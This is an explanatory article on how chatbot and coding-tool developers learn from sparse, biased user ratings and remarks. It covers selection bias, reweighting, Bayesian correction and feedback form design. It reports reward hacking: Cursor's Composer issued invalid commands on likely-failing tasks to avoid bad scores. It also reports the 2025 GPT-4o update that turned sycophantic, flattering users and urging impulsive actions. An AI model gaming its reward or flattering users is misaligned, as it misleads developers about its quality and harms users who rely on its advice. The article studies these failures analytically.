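The framework allows the chance of seeing a reward to depend on the reward itself. Parisi's random monitor, for example, always showed rewards of zero but hid half of the others. This did not bias the agent's estimates when the same action in the same state always produced the same reward. But suppose an action leads to +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and a teacher reports 90% of the bad results and 10% of the good ones. The true average is 0, but the average of the reported results is −0.8. An agent that estimates hidden rewards from visible ones would avoid a harmless action, and asking the same teacher more often would make it more confident in the wrong estimate.

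## What can be learned from chatbot users when most never give a rating?

A chatbot's millions of users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after each answer, but most press neither. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) give a typical response rate of 0.5% to 5% in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. Unhappy users are more likely to respond, so the developer is in the same position as an agent whose teacher reports mostly bad results.

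### How users' reactions reach a developer

Ratings are the easiest reactions to collect. In Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots, Microsoft totals thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on an analytics page for the bot's builder. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns when it tries a new version of ChatGPT on a small group of users, a comparison known as an A/B test. It has also used thumbs ratings as a reward in training. ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that combines ratings with support tickets, social media posts and user behaviour, then sorts this feedback by problem.

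Users also judge an answer when they reword their question or reply that the answer was wrong. These reactions are in the chat log, but a program has to find them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model search real conversations for four kinds of negative remark: a repeated or reworded request, a correction, a complaint without a correction, and a request for clarification.

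An abandoned chat leaves only a last message and the time it was sent. Such chats may affect the usage patterns OpenAI watches, but neither OpenAI nor the two coding companies discussed next describe using abandoned chats as a reward.

### Training on accepted suggestions

Coding tools get a reaction to far more of their output than chatbots do, because a programmer has to accept a suggestion or carry on without it. In the code editor Cursor, a model called Tab predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these decisions.

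In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers who worked as much as before would have accepted about the same number of suggestions. The gain therefore came mainly from leaving out unwanted ones.

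GitHub uses the same kind of data more cautiously. It trains its next-edit model on recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and on scores from a large language model that grades suggestions. It decides which version to release based on how often ordinary users accept or hide suggestions.

Users who don't accept a suggestion haven't always rejected it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified open-source assistant that reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It would therefore report a rejection when a programmer takes 12 seconds to check a long suggestion. Suppose users would accept a suggestion 40% of the time but need more than 10 seconds in half of those cases. The recorded acceptance rate would be 20%, and under Cursor's example rewards the model would learn to stop showing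 a useful suggestion.

Leaving out missing responses can also go wrong if the model can cause them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

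Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. TAMER can safely skip steps without feedback because its agent can't stop the teacher from giving feedback.

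### When the ratings come mostly from unhappy users

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 830 are good and 170 are bad. Users rate 2% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones, and every rating is correct. The developer receives about 17 thumbs-up and 34 thumbs-down. Only 33% of the ratings are positive, although 83% of the answers were good.

Ratings are therefore missing not at random, as may also have been the case for Cobot. Collecting more of them would not help, because the share of positive ratings would still be 33% even with a million answers.

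The ratings can still help compare two versions of the chatbot. If a new version gives 900 good answers and users' rating habits stay the same, about 18 of 38 ratings will be positive, or 47%. The developer can tell that the chatbot has improved, but the apparent gain is about twice the real one. If the new version also changes which users leave ratings, the share of positive ratings may even move in the opposite direction from quality.

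### Reweighting by topic

Post-stratification is a standard way to correct a survey whose respondents are not typical. The analyst divides the population into groups, estimates the result within each group, and combines the estimates according to the groups' true sizes.

Suppose a chatbot answers 8,000 questions about recipes and 2,000 about code. It is right 90% of the time on recipes and 40% on code. Users rate 2% of the recipe answers and 20% of the code answers:

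| Topic | Answers | Ratings | Positive ratings | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 8,000 | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| Code | 2,000 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Together | 10,000 | 560 | 304 | 54% |

The overall figure of 54% is too low because code accounts for a fifth of the answers but most of the ratings. Weighting each topic by its share of the answers gives the correct figure, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

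Reweighting the topics works only if users within each topic are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. If people whose recipe failed are more likely to respond than people whose recipe worked, the 90% is too low, and reweighting doesn't fix it.

### Modelling who responds

Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct for both kinds of bias. Their program groups conversations by the meaning of the user's request. For each topic, it estimates the share of answers that are good, how often users rate good answers, and how often they rate bad ones. For topics with few ratings, it also uses information from the other topics.

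The difficulty is that each topic provides only two useful counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, for three unknown numbers. In the example with 1,000 answers, each row below would produce about 17 thumbs-up and 34 thumbs-down:

| Share of good answers | Good answers rated | Bad answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 83% | 2% | 20% |

Computation alone is not enough to choose between these rows. Morandi and Viswanathan add prior probabilities, which express what a developer might expect before seeing the data. They expect users to rate about 7% of good answers and to be about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. Both figures can vary considerably between topics.

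They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers scored by the language model GPT-4. They counted the 62.5% of answers that scored 7 or more out of 10 as good. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the answers. Within a topic, these users were up to 10 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
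|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ratings | 26% | – |
| Post-stratification by topic | 38% | – |
| Bayesian, same two response rates for every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| Bayesian, rates vary by topic, weak priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| Bayesian, rates vary by topic, informative priors | 55% | 38–72% |

With the informative priors, the error stayed between 4 and 13 percentage points as the researchers varied the strength of the bias. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but it was typically 40 points wide. When users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, there was no bias to correct, and the correction increased the error from 2.5 points to 12.5.

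The test also favoured the method. The simulated users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, and the average was 7%, exactly where the prior was centred. The program also dropped about half of the conversations because they fitted no topic, but the developer of a real chatbot would want to know about those too.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the overall shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, provisionally assuming that half of all answers are good. In the example above, this gives the middle row of the table of response rates. The centre of the priors then implies 50% quality whatever the ratings are, and only the priors' width and the differences between topics can move the estimate. They argue that the priors are wide enough for any quality between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. Yet the deployed system they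 cite as evidence of the problem has a "recovered true quality" of 83%, which is outside that range, compared with 34% according to its ratings.

These production figures and the typical response rate of 0.5% to 5% come from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025). It is a defensive publication, which puts an invention on record so that nobody else can patent it. Morandi is an author of both works, and the later one does not name the deployed system or explain how the 83% was established. The figures illustrate how large the bias could be, but they are weak evidence of its usual size.

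A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by judging a random sample of answers. With 100 answers and a true quality of 62.5%, the 95% interval would be about 19 points wide, half the width of the Bayesian one. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small sample like this to check their method.

### When users reward the wrong thing

The simulated users in that test always rated answers correctly. Real users may approve of an answer that is bad for them, and correcting for missing ratings cannot solve this.

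On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

One of the changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which involved memory and more recent data.

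The checks before release had a similar weakness. If people reward flattery, an A/B test based partly on their ratings will favour it, just as the training did. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

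Suppose every user rates every answer, and 80% approve of flattering advice about a bad business plan while 60% approve of an honest warning. Training on these ratings still favours flattery. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, all the ratings were correct, and the error came entirely from who gave them. A higher response rate helps with that error if it brings in the people who were silent, but a developer needs a different measure of quality to detect flattery. OpenAI responded to this problem by adding tests for sycophancy and giving expert testers' concerns more weight.

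### What a remark adds

Unlike a thumbs-down, a written remark may explain what was wrong with an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much such remarks help a model correct faulty answers. They took 500 difficult questions with answers from a strong model, and had another model insert errors into the answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. That model also wrote a remark explaining how to fix each error. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without the remark. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 examples from real conversations.

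| Source of the remarks | Model | Problem fixed without the remark | Problem fixed with the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Larger | 86% | 96% |
| | Smaller | 49% | 81% |
| Written by real users | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

The paper's main result is that simulated remarks raised the share of cases resolved by 9 to 32 percentage points, which the paper reports as 9% to 32% more cases. With real users' remarks, the table shows gains of 19 and 27 points, although the paper gives the range as 16 to 27. When a simulated remark said only that the answer was wrong, much as a thumbs-down does, the gain fell to 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

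The results for real users are less certain. A language model judged whether each new answer dealt with the user's remark. This favours the version that had seen the remark, and users can be wrong. The judge agreed closely with human annotators on the simulated data (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

Earlier research had found such remarks too noisy to be useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation method, in which a language model acted as judge and chose the better of two answers. They looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. When the feedback came from real users, the judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

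They think this happens because a model has trouble recognising a correction it could not have made itself. To test this, they had the larger model judge pairs of answers by the smaller one. It chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback to do so. Judges also tended to reward improvements in style, while feedback led to more changes in content. A developer who uses a language model to fill in missing ratings may therefore miss the errors that only users notice.

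The models in this study revised individual answers but were not trained further. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this. They also judged only 48% of the real remarks to be useful for everyone. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the remark helps that user but shouldn't change the recipe for others.

### How the feedback form affects who responds

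A developer's design choices influence which users respond. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to examine 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The other 32 almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback much less often, or in less detail. This design could produce a surplus of complaints even if happy and unhappy users were equally willing to respond.

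The researchers also had 24 eBay employees evaluate feedback forms, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Some products hid the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons until the user hovered over an answer or pressed and held it. Participants often disagreed about whether a thumb rated the latest answer or the whole feature. When they imagined a serious problem, such as harmful content, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it. A low number of thumbs-down ratings may therefore hide the worst failures.

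Frik and colleagues recommend placing clearly visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below each answer, with an optional list of common problems and a text box. They would also add a separate way to report serious problems, explain how the company uses feedback, and thank users for it. Participants mostly preferred thumbs to a five-star scale, which one participant described as having "too many shades of gray". The study did not measure whether the new design raises response rates or draws feedback from a more typical group of users.

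### What a silent user may mean

A user who gives no rating may be satisfied, may have given up, may never have noticed the buttons, or may have believed a wrong answer. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls the last case an invisible failure, in which the answer was wrong or inadequate but the user didn't catch the problem or react to it, and may even have thanked the chatbot.

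In the example with 1,000 answers, about 949 received no rating, and 86% of those were good, compared with 83% of all answers. A missing rating is very weak evidence that an answer was good, because nearly all users give no rating whether the answer is good or bad. A developer who counted every missing rating as approval would estimate that 97% of answers were good, or 2% if they counted each one as disapproval.

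A program can also estimate satisfaction from the text of unrated conversations. National Review quotes a study of ChatGPT use that compared such estimates with direct ratings, and both were higher for messages that asked for information or advice. But *How People Use ChatGPT*, an article in the newsletter Thoughtful Technologist, says that the study checked its classifiers on only 149 conversations, and that human annotators barely agreed about the quality of the interactions, with a kappa of 0.13. If people can't judge a user's satisfaction from a transcript, their labels are a poor test of a program's estimates.

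Morandi and Viswanathan simulated their silent users, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied people who had given feedback, so neither study tested what silence means. A direct test would select unrated conversations at random, ask those users whether the answer had helped, and have an expert separately check the answer for errors. The users' replies would distinguish those who were satisfied from those who had given up, and the expert's check would show how many of the satisfied users had missed an error.
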